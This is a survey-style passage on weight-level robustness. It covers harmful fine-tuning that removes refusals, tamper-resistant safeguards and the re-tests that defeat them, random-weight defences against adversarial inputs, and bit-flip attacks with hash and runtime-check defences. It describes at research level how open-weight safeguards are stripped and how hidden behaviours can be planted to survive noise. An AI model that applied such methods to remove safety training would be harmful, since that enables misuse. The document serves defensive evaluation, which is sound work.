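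### Three directions of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. For each kind, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a direction, scaled it to the same length as the noise, and added it to the original weights.

The first direction led to the official long-context version of the model, chosen as an example of training on data similar to the original. Scores in this direction followed much the same curve as under random noise. The second direction came from one pass of training on Alpaca, whose general instructions differ more from the original data. Scores stayed stable over a narrower region and dropped more steeply at its edge. The third direction came from ten training steps on harmful requests. Refusals collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

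Training on Alpaca is also well meant, so intent doesn't explain the difference between the first two. The third result doesn't quite fit the paper's opening summary, which describes harmful fine-tuning as moving in nearly the worst direction and rapidly degrading the model's capabilities. Every score collapsed in the worst direction, and an attacker has no use for a model like that. Harmful fine-tuning moved the model in a more selective direction, which a search for the greatest overall damage would miss.

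Because the directions are given equal lengths, the plots can extend far beyond the change that training made. If the third direction comes from the harmful run whose length the paper gives as 0.071, a change along it as long as noise of 0.001 per weight is about 1,200 times as long as the change from training. The plots therefore compare directions, and most of their points are not models an attacker would produce.

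### Safety behaviour under random noise

Whether safety is more fragile than general ability under random noise depends on the model. Chen and colleagues found that the basin for refusals was as wide as the one for basic language ability in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much narrower in Mistral-8B-2410.

Random noise can occasionally do what an attacker wants. Peng and colleagues print answers from Llama-2-7B-chat at five points along one random direction. After a shift of a quarter of each layer's length one way, the model still solved a simple arithmetic problem but also complied with a harmful request, which it still refused after the same shift the other way. After a shift of half the length either way, it wrote nonsense. These are single examples, but they show that a model can lose its refusals before its fluency even when the direction is random.

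The width and depth of the basin also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. On VISAGE, which averages a model's safety margin over random shifts, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74.11 with its default prompt and 20.78 with none. Removing the prompt lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score by less than five points. An attacker who runs the model privately can delete the prompt, so a score measured with it may overstate how much the weights contribute to safety.

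### Does a wide basin predict resistance?

Peng and colleagues propose using VISAGE to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning. They tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | After 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
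|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

The model with the higher score did slightly better each time, but with only two models this would happen by chance half the time. Another table in the same paper gives Vicuna's score as 77.37. The difference also matters little in practice, since ten examples break both models. Mixing 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones kept both models refusing. This helps an honest customer, but an attacker can leave the safe examples out.

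No larger test of the prediction seems to exist. Chen and colleagues widened the basin of a small model, but they fine-tuned it only on harmless data, and their smoothing guarantee covers only weight changes much smaller than the smallest harmful update they measured. *AsFT* (2025), which builds on the work of Peng and colleagues, defines a safety basin by shifts along two random directions, so a model that fits the definition may still have steep directions that fine-tuning can follow.

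*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It ran nine attacks on 21 models with published weights, using 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmful answers after at least one attack. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each model's highest score fell between 0.86 and 0.90, which leaves very little variation for basin width to predict.

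A wider basin may not protect a model against retraining. Larger models tend to have wider basins, and Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2 had a wider safety basin with 13 billion weights than with 7 billion. But when Hossain and colleagues trained models on 64 harmful examples, the larger ones scored higher for harmfulness. Llama 3 scored 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 scored 0.86 with 32 billion and 0.81 with 8 billion. Part of the increase may come from larger models writing more specific and convincing answers, which raise the score. Hossain and colleagues also didn't measure the basins of these models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

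### Simulating the attacker during training

A developer can also try to harden a model against retraining directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR, which includes the attacker's training inside the developer's own:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling its internal response to dangerous text.
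2. Fine-tune a copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. Measure how well the safeguard survived in the copy, and compute the gradient there.
4. Apply this gradient to the original weights, together with a second gradient that preserves ordinary abilities.

They repeat the last three steps 750 times. If a(w) is the change that the simulated attack makes to the weights w, the training minimizes

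λ₁ · L_safe(w + a(w)) + λ₂ · L_keep(w)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Sharpness-aware minimization has a similar form, but TAR replaces its single step up the slope with a whole training run.

The choice of L_safe matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, than maximizing the attacker's loss. When they maximized the loss, the model learned to raise it for the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Training the attacked copy to stay as uncertain as possible about dangerous text eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

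The experiments tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The scores after an attack are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. For comparison, the table includes RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

| Subject | No safeguard (%) | RMU, before and after attack (%) | TAR, before and after attack (%) | Other knowledge, no safeguard and TAR (%) |
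|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2, 64.9 | 28.1, 35.2 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5, 46.0 | 28.4, 27.1 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5, 42.2 | 23.6, 28.6 | 68.2, 60.7 |

Fine-tuning undoes most of the effect of RMU but little of the effect of TAR. However, TAR lowers scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the model trained with TAR answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

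An average over attacks can mislead, just as an average over random noise can, because an attacker will pick the attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR less reliable against methods that train only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not used. They expect developers could patch such gaps, but each patch covers only attacks someone has thought of.

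Other methods take less compute or are more drastic. Vaccine, which introduced perturbation-aware alignment, disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training so that they become less sensitive to later changes. SEAM tries to make the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions, so that learning from harmful text damages the model's performance on harmless text.

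### How the claims fared in independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and an older method, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise pushes the model's internal response to harmful questions towards random noise. Its designers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

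For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code, data and training settings, but ran the attack five times with the training examples in different random orders. The original test had kept the order fixed. For both methods, trying different random orders was enough to make the safeguard fail under almost the original test conditions. Small changes to the training program, its settings or the wording of the test questions could also change the result drastically. The original test of RepNoise had followed a single path through weight space, and a safeguard that blocks one path may not block others nearby.

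According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's designers once claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the version of the TAR paper that cites Qi and colleagues' re-test claims resistance to hundreds. *TamperBench* describes a wider pattern of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, says designers have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but defenses withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them.

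Hossain and colleagues also applied seven safeguards to each of three models and attacked the protected models. Four of the safeguards, including one called Booster, left the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models. T-Vaccine, a later version of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from around 0.4 to below 0.10 and still left an average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

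Safeguards did better against a weaker attacker. When the attacker used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned version of Booster lowered the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such an attack resembles careless customization more than determined misuse, so Booster may still be worth using to guard against carelessness. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models, even after tuning.

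A safeguard may also fail without retraining. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning, raising the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the rating that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Training steps are a poor unit for such a rating because one step can process a few examples or thousands. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout the attack, not just before and after it, which shows when a safeguard fails.

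### Leaving the knowledge out

Most of these safeguards hide or suppress something the model has already learned, so an attacker only has to restore access to it. If the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training begins, the attacker has to supply that material and train the model on it. This should take more data, because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text.

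O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing their filtering takes up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens. That is orders of magnitude more than it takes to undo safeguards added after training. The same paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

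Retraining still costs little. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. For protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, the 2026 study estimates that one full attack costs about $50. Its models had at most 3 billion weights, and larger models would cost more per step. It is less clear how the number of steps grows with size. Filtering out viral proteins impaired the larger models more on tasks involving such proteins, without making any of them worse on other proteins.

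*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. During pre-training on filtered text, the method adds steps that raise the model's loss on unwanted text. The experiments used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

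Filtering also has gaps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Researchers don't know which training texts produce which abilities. And filtering can do little about harmful behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as writing abusive messages.

After filtering, an attacker has to move the weights a long way because the model has a lot to learn. Filtering doesn't depend on noise tolerance or on the weights sitting in a wide or flat region, and a test with random noise wouldn't measure how far the weights have to move.

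### Planted behaviour can tolerate noise too

Noise tolerance can also favour the attacker. In *HarmRLVR* (2025), a model that originally had a wide safety basin complied with many harmful requests after harmful retraining, and kept doing so across the whole range of random weight noise tested.

This doesn't show that the retraining produced a change that is especially resistant to noise. A language model without safety training tends to answer whatever it receives, and there is no reason to expect random noise to bring refusals back. Watermarks are better evidence that a very specific planted behaviour can survive noise, and even long fine-tuning, if the training that plants it adds noise to the weights. An attacker could use the same training to protect a hidden behaviour.

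If a model's behaviour survives random noise, the developer may therefore have trained that behaviour into it, or someone else may have added it later. Passing a noise test is no sign that the weights are the ones the developer released. This leaves open whether noise can expose some hidden behaviours.

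## Whether weight noise helps against adversarial inputs

Several defences against adversarial inputs add noise to a network's weights, even though such inputs don't change the weights. One reason to expect this to help is that changing the weights in the first layer can have exactly the same effect as changing the input.

### Matching an input change with a weight change

A fully connected first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W. Changing the input by e changes the result by We, while changing the weights by D changes it by Dx. If

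Dx = We

the rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases and gives the same answer.

For any nonzero x, the smallest first-layer weight change with the same effect as the input change e has Euclidean length ‖We‖/‖x‖. A network that keeps its answer on x under every first-layer weight change of length r therefore keeps it under every input change e for which ‖We‖ is at most r‖x‖. In the six-weight network, moving the input from (1, 2) to (1.48, 1.52) had the same effect as adding 0.3 to w₄. Here ‖We‖ is 0.6 and ‖x‖ is 2.24, so the smallest matching weight change has a length of only 0.27 and adds 0.12 to w₃ and 0.24 to w₄.

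Only worst-case tolerance carries over in this way. The attacker chooses e, which determines D, and random draws of D are rarely close to it. Training on weight errors may not help even against random input errors. Stutz and colleagues found no benefit from it when the errors were in the input images.

The match also fails for many real networks. A convolutional filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours uses the same 27 weights at all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so a change to the filter usually can't reproduce the effect of an arbitrary change to the image. In deeper layers, an input change can match a weight change only if the earlier layers can produce the right values. Tolerance of changes to the deeper weights plays no part in the match.

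Chen and colleagues apply the argument to language models, whose first layer turns each token into an embedding. They argue that fragile weights also make a model vulnerable to jailbreaks, inputs that get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and that widening the basin would help against both. But the input change that solves the equation usually mixes fractions of many tokens, and a user can only type whole tokens.

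The embeddings of different tokens are also far apart. If each embedding consists of 4,000 numbers with a magnitude of about 0.02, two unrelated tokens are about 1.8 apart. Replacing one with the other is equivalent to a weight change more than 400 times as long as the radius of 0.0038 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the smoothing guarantee is far too small to cover even one changed word.

### Drawing new weights for every input

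Noise can also protect a network by making adversarial inputs harder to find. Attackers usually find these inputs by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the network draws new random weights each time it runs, the attacker computes the gradient for one set of weights, but the network processes the resulting input with another.

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, make the weights of one layer random. Each weight is μ + σδ, where δ is drawn from a standard normal distribution each time the network runs. Training sets μ and σ. A lower limit on σ keeps gradients dissimilar across draws, and an upper limit preserves accuracy.

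The lower limit matters because ordinary training tends to remove the noise. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in an earlier defence that learned how much noise to add to the weights or to the values inside the network. The paper's own method adds noise to layer outputs and rewards larger noise during training. The paper reports that this method made networks 4–7% more robust against two gradient attacks.

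The table shows the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is normally the most damaging of the three.

| Weights in the random layer | Ordinary images | One gradient step | 20 gradient steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison network) | 81.84 | 56.70 | 52.16 | 47.69 |
| Random, no lower limit | 83.64 | 58.93 | 54.59 | 54.99 |
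| Random, with a lower limit | 83.69 | 66.49 | 69.48 | 73.56 |

Against AutoAttack, the full method gains nearly 26 points. A larger network, a Wide ResNet, improved from 52.24% to 74.23%.

These results are suspicious, though, because the network with random weights and a lower limit becomes more accurate as the attacks get stronger, while the comparison network becomes less accurate, as expected. Twenty careful steps should do at least as much harm as one, so the stronger attacks must be missing harmful inputs. Another gradient attack, which uses momentum, reduced the accuracy of the network with random weights to 65.47%. The true gain over the comparison network's 47.69% is therefore at most 18 points, and a better attack might reduce it further.

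In Ma and colleagues' test procedure, the attacker uses a single draw of the weights for the whole attack, but an attacker who knows about the defence has no reason to use only one.

### Averaging over the noise

The main objection to random defences is that an attacker can average the randomness away. With n draws a₁ to aₙ of the noise, the attacker follows

(1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(f(x; w + aᵢ))

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The part of the gradient that all the draws share stays the same, and the random part shrinks with the square root of n. Suppose that the random part is three times as long as the shared part and at right angles to it. A single gradient then has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared direction, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 0.73, and 100 draws raise it to 0.96. The attack takes 100 times as much computation, but anyone who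 has the weights and knows the noise level can run it.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested several defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker plans for the defence. They began with networks that add noise to the image or compress it. Against an attacker who ignored the defence, these methods restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 85%. An attacker who expected noise and had enough computation reduced it to zero again.

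RobustNet, which adds noise before every convolutional layer both in training and in use, resisted attack better. Averaging gradients over 10 noise draws lowered its accuracy by only about 10% compared with an ordinary gradient attack, and further draws had little effect. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that RobustNet hides its gradients, but that averaging doesn't fully recover them. The remaining resistance could be real, or a better attack might overcome it. RobustNet adds its noise to the image and the values inside the network rather than to the weights, so the result may not carry over to weight noise.

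The results for weight noise are less encouraging. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected accuracy on ordinary inputs but gave no protection against adversarial ones. Noise of 0.02 reduced the network to guessing unless it had been trained with the noise. With such training, noise of 0.07 gave some protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. A network trained without noise therefore could not tolerate enough of it to protect against adversarial inputs.

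### Noisy analog chips

Analog chips have inherently noisy weights. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test on a real chip of whether this noise protects against adversarial inputs. Earlier evidence came from simulations. The paper cites *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) for the finding that attacks work less well on analog hardware when the attacker doesn't know about the hardware. Others have proposed attacks that exploit the hardware's errors.

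The chip can hold about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory. Lammie and colleagues trained a small image classifier for CIFAR-10 with noise in its weights and programmed it onto the chip. They used three attacks. Projected gradient descent follows the gradient in small steps and can change every pixel. The other two don't need a gradient: Square tries random square patches, and OnePixel changes very few pixels. They measured an attack's success as the share of correctly classified images for which it changed the answer.

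Under all three attacks, the original software network was the easiest to fool, followed by the software network trained with noise, a digital version with 4-bit weights and finally the chip. Accuracy on ordinary images fell in the same order: 88.42%, 87.80%, 86.56% and 84.31%. Lower accuracy alone probably doesn't explain why some were harder to fool, because gradient attacks on the software network kept succeeding about 85% of the time as its accuracy rose from 64% to 88% during training.

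The noise-trained software network ranked second even though it has no noise when it runs and the attacker had its exact gradients. Its extra resistance therefore can't come from randomness at deployment. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2025) reports a significant improvement from similar training, even when the designer knows little about which device faults will occur.

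The comparison makes the chip look more robust than it is, because Lammie and colleagues prepared most of the attacks on it with a simulation. They also tested an attacker with full access to the hardware, who estimated the stored weights from 2,000 multiplications on each array and then computed gradients from values measured on the chip. These attacks worked better than those prepared with the simulation, but not as well as attacks on the digital version. Estimating the weights this way averages out some of the read noise, but each step of the attack still relies on a single noisy pass through the chip. Averaging over repeated passes might make the attack more effective.

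Square and OnePixel don't use gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain why they also performed poorly. Both attacks keep or discard changes by comparing scores, and noise in the scores can lead to the wrong choice. Dziedzic and Krishnan saw a similar attack fail against RobustNet for this reason. An attacker could reduce the problem by repeating each query and averaging the scores, but this would take more queries.

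In simulations, Lammie and colleagues adjusted different kinds of noise until each lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 5 points. Noise drawn once, when the chip writes the weights, protected as well as noise redrawn at every use. If the attacker worked on the same simulated chip, fixed noise would have hidden nothing, so this result suggests that part of the protection is real. Noise in the outputs of the arrays protected better than noise in the weights. Weight noise alone matched the chip's resistance to attack only when it lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while the chip itself lost about 4.

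They also simulated RoBERTa, a language network with 125 million weights, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The simulated chip was again harder to fool. But some of the altered sentences had changed meaning. In one, a wish to visit museums and art galleries turned into something about a movie, so the original answer may no longer have been correct.

An adversarial input prepared for one analog chip may fail on another because each chip has its own errors, which makes large-scale attacks harder. But Lammie and colleagues expect this protection to shrink as engineers make the devices more precise, and they suggest that designers could add output noise on purpose.

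### Harmful weights in training, fixed weights in use

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the weights only during training. It builds on adversarial training, where the network learns from images that an attack has altered. The training program looks for weights w that minimize

max over v of the average over images of [max over e of L(f(x + e; w + v))]

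where e is a small change to each image and v is a change to the weights, limited to a small fraction of each layer's length. Each training step works roughly like this:

1. Search for a harmful change to each image in the batch.
2. Search for a single change to the weights that raises the loss on all these altered images.
3. Compute the gradient with both changes in place.
4. Restore the weights and update them with that gradient.

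The method resembles sharpness-aware minimization with altered images. Its purpose is to make resistance learned on the training images carry over to new ones.

This method searches for harmful weight changes, whereas a noisy chip changes its weights at random. The method's changes are also absent when the network runs, so the attacker faces fixed weights with exact gradients. This makes any measured resistance easier to trust, because an attack can't have failed by following the gradient of the wrong random draw.

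### Weight changes that spare accuracy

A network's resistance to adversarial inputs depends on its weights, so an attacker who can change them may be able to remove it. In *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) searched for weight changes that keep the loss low on ordinary images but make it high on adversarial ones. They started from two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and limited the change in each weight to a percentage of its value. Adversarial accuracy below is the percentage of images the network still classifies correctly when an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

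| Change to the weights | VGG19, ordinary accuracy | VGG19, adversarial accuracy | ResNet-56, ordinary accuracy | ResNet-56, adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% | 83.1% | 48.5% |
| Random, up to 2% | 80% | 39% | 82.9% | 48.0% |
| Chosen, up to 2% | 78% | 38% | 84% | 39% |
| Random, up to 10% | 78% | 34% | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| Chosen, up to 10% | 77% | 8% | 87% | 1% |

With a limit of 10%, random changes lowered VGG19's ordinary accuracy by only 2 points but its adversarial accuracy by 11 points. A noise test that measured only ordinary accuracy would miss most of that loss. Random changes also reduced the resistance of both networks, whereas noise increased it in Lammie and colleagues' experiments. Their network had not been adversarially trained, so it had much less resistance to lose.

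The chosen weight changes eliminate nearly all accuracy on adversarial inputs in both networks, while ResNet-56 becomes more accurate on ordinary images. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, so a change that undoes the training can restore that accuracy.

The first-layer equation helps explain how a weight change can do this without affecting ordinary answers. If Dx = 0, the change doesn't affect the output for x, but it can still greatly affect the output for x + e, because De need not be zero. In the six-weight network, adding 0.4 to w₃ and subtracting 0.2 from w₄ leaves the output for (1, 2) at exactly 0.5, but reduces the length of the shortest input change that turns this yes into a no from 0.28 to 0.19.

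Yu and colleagues use the same idea to prove that such weight changes exist for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, under certain conditions. To cover a whole collection of images, their proof requires a direction in which the images don't vary. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every image of a handwritten digit, an attacker can change the weights attached to it without affecting the network's answers on ordinary images, and then brighten that pixel to cause a mistake.

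Making a single image vulnerable took much smaller weight changes. Yu and colleagues picked 100 images that VGG19 classified correctly even under attack. For each of the 100, they found a change of at most 2% per weight that let an attack on that image succeed, while VGG19 still classified the unattacked image correctly.

Widening the network, which might add redundancy, made little difference. With chosen changes of up to 4%, a VGG19 made 2.5 times as wide had the same adversarial accuracy as the original, 30%. Adding 32 layers lowered adversarial accuracy to 19%.

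## The view that stored weights should be checked rather than hardened

Hardening a network only raises the number of bit flips or training steps an attacker needs. An alternative is to check whether the weights have changed at all. Digital weights are a sequence of bits, and a computer can compare two sequences exactly. The comparison does not depend on the direction or length of the change or on the curvature of the loss, so it works as well for a fragile network as for a robust one.

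### Hashes and signatures

Comparing a model with a trusted copy requires access to that copy, which can be hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. A cryptographic hash function replaces the copy with a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. It reads the file in small blocks and mixes each one into a running 256-bit state, in a way nobody knows how to reverse or steer.

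Flipping one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Adding 0.3 to w₄ in the six-weight network therefore changes the hash about as much as flipping the last bit of w₄. The chance that an altered file happens to have the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to build such a file on purpose.

Simpler checksums don't have this second property, so one that is excellent at catching accidental changes can be useless against deliberate ones. Adler-32, for example, keeps two running sums of the bytes in a file. A random change has roughly a 1 in 4 billion chance of leaving both sums the same, but adding 1 to one byte, subtracting 2 from the next and adding 1 to the one after that usually leaves them unchanged.

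A hash only helps users who have the right one, and someone who replaces a model file on a website may also replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures solve this problem with a pair of keys. The developer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An attacker without the private key has no practical way to sign an altered file. Users still have to get the public key from a source they trust, but one key can cover all of a developer's models.

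Signatures stop an attacker who swaps the model file on its way to users, even one who spreads tiny changes over billions of weights, but not someone who tampers with the model before the developer signs it.

A program that checks the file only when it loads will also miss later changes in memory. It could hash the weights again at intervals, but at 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 16-bit model with 7 billion weights takes 7 seconds. Doing this before every answer would be very slow, and hourly checks could leave a damaged model in use for nearly an hour.

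### Memory that repairs its own errors

Error-correcting memory checks much smaller pieces of data each time the computer reads them. A simple code protects four data bits with three check bits. In a row of seven bits, the check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4, and each makes the number of ones even within its group:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
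- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and adding their numbers gives the position of the error, 6. If bits 3 and 5 both flip, the same two checks fail, so the memory flips bit 6 to correct it, which leaves three wrong bits instead of two.

Common memory codes add eight check bits to every 64 data bits. Seven of them locate a single error, and the eighth reveals when there are two, though the code can't repair both. Three or more errors may go unnoticed. If each bit is wrong with probability p, the chance of at least two errors among the 64 data bits is

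1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ − 64p(1 − p)⁶³

At p = 1%, this gives the 13.5% that rules out such codes for low-voltage memory. Memory at its normal voltage has a much lower error rate. If one bit in a billion were wrong, about 2 words in 10¹⁵ would have two errors. A 14-gigabyte model has 1.75 billion words, so about one copy in 280,000 would contain a word the memory couldn't repair.

Rowhammer attacks fall between these cases. The most vulnerable of 40 memory modules in a survey had about 65 weak bits per million. If their positions were independent, a gigabyte would have about 1,100 words with two weak bits and one or two words with three. Error correction therefore removes nearly all of an attacker's options, but perhaps not all of them. Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer on error-correcting memory too.

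### Attacks on the program

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the program that uses them. Deep-learning compilers turn a network into a standalone program whose instructions sit in memory near the weights. Flipping one bit can change an instruction for copying a number so that it ends the calculation early instead. The output is then wrong even though the weights still match their hash.

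Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attacked 16 such programs without knowing their weights. They needed only the network's design, which is often public, because programs with the same design share many of their vulnerable bits. On real memory modules, an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced a network to guessing. Storing the weights as integers didn't prevent this, and no amount of noise tolerance in the weights would have either.

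The program that performs a check is also vulnerable. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *BitShield* that flipping a single bit in the comparison routine can make a check accept any weights. In 13 compiled image classifiers, they found that about 2.9% of the program's bits could each, if flipped alone, reduce the network to guessing.

### Checking a network while it runs

BitShield protects compiled networks against changes to both the weights and the program. It has three parts:

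1. Before each layer runs, a routine computes a checksum of the program's code and stops the program if the result is wrong.
2. A guard calculates how the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the network's answer back into an even guess among all classes. It adds up the sizes of these changes and raises an alarm if the total falls outside the range seen on the training data, plus a margin.
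3. The program stores some of the guard's numbers in scrambled form and needs the correct code checksum to unscramble them.

The third part protects the guard itself. Suppose the number is 0110 and the program's correct checksum is 1010. The program compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1100. Repeating the operation with 1010 restores 0110. An altered program has a different checksum, such as 1011, so it gets 0111 instead. The guard then calculates with wrong numbers and will probably raise an alarm.

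Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested BitShield by simulating Rowhammer attacks on ten compiled image classifiers. The simulated attackers fully knew the network and the defence, but could flip only the weak bits of the simulated memory. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without triggering an alarm or causing a crash.

| Attacker | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
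|---|---|---|
| Changes the program, for maximum damage | 100% | 0% |
| Changes the program, for slight damage | 100% | 0% |
| Changes the weights | 96.24% | 7.48% |

BitShield stopped 97.51% of attacks on average and made the networks 2.47% slower. That average is higher than the result for weights alone because two of the three attackers targeted the program. For one network, a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10, 24.8% of the attacks on weights succeeded. When the attacker could avoid up to 90% of the weight bits that most affect the guard, the attacks' average success rate rose to 15.29%.

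These successes are possible because the guard checks for unusual behaviour in the last layer instead of comparing the weights with a trusted record. A harmful flip can therefore pass if the total stays within the normal range. An exact hash would detect the same flip but take longer to compute. The 3% criterion also excludes attacks meant to cause a wrong answer for only one image.

*BitShield* compares its system with three earlier defences against attackers who change only weights and try to evade the defence. Aegis lets the network stop at different layers for different inputs, so a flipped bit in a later layer may have no effect. DeepAttest checks a fingerprint embedded in the weights, and NeuroPots plants decoys that attract the attacker's search and monitors them.

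| Defence | Added running time | Loss of accuracy | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | none | 1.24% | 63.76% |
| DeepAttest | 7.20% | at most 0.09% | 90.00% |
| NeuroPots | 3.93% | 1.38% | 100.00% |
| BitShield | 2.47% | 0% | 92.52% |

NeuroPots did best in this comparison, but decoys work only if the attacker's search selects them. None of the four protected a language model in these tests.

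### Finding and repairing the damage

After detecting a fault, the owner can reload the whole model from a trusted copy. Karamat and colleagues argue that this is often impractical for large language models, because reading so much data is slow and the saved copy may also be damaged. Their system, BitFlipScope, first looks for the part of the model that contains the fault.

If a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope runs both on the same inputs and compares their internal values block by block. The values start to diverge at the damaged block. The system then hashes the groups of weights in the affected part of that block and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. For a model with 16 blocks, this cuts the number of comparisons from about 1.9 billion to 17 million. Replacing the damaged weights restored full accuracy in every case tested.

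Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope finds the damaged block by making each block's contribution a little stronger or weaker and measuring how much the loss changes, which reveals the block whose contribution is abnormal. It then switches that block off, which language models often tolerate because neighbouring blocks do similar work. In Llama 3.2 3B, one flip lowered accuracy on MMLU from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the block raised it to 51%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

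Karamat and colleagues used an existing attack method to choose the flips, mostly one at a time, and the attacker didn't try to avoid detection. The search that works without a clean copy might miss a flip that affects only a few requests, because the loss might not change enough.

Keeping extra copies of critical values allows faster repair. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit accounts for most of the damage from random errors. Storing that bit three times and taking the majority value would increase the memory needed by 25%. At a 1% error rate, the top bit would then be wrong only 0.03% of the time, because two copies would have to fail together. An attacker would have to flip two bits instead of one, so the copies would help much less against tampering than against random errors.

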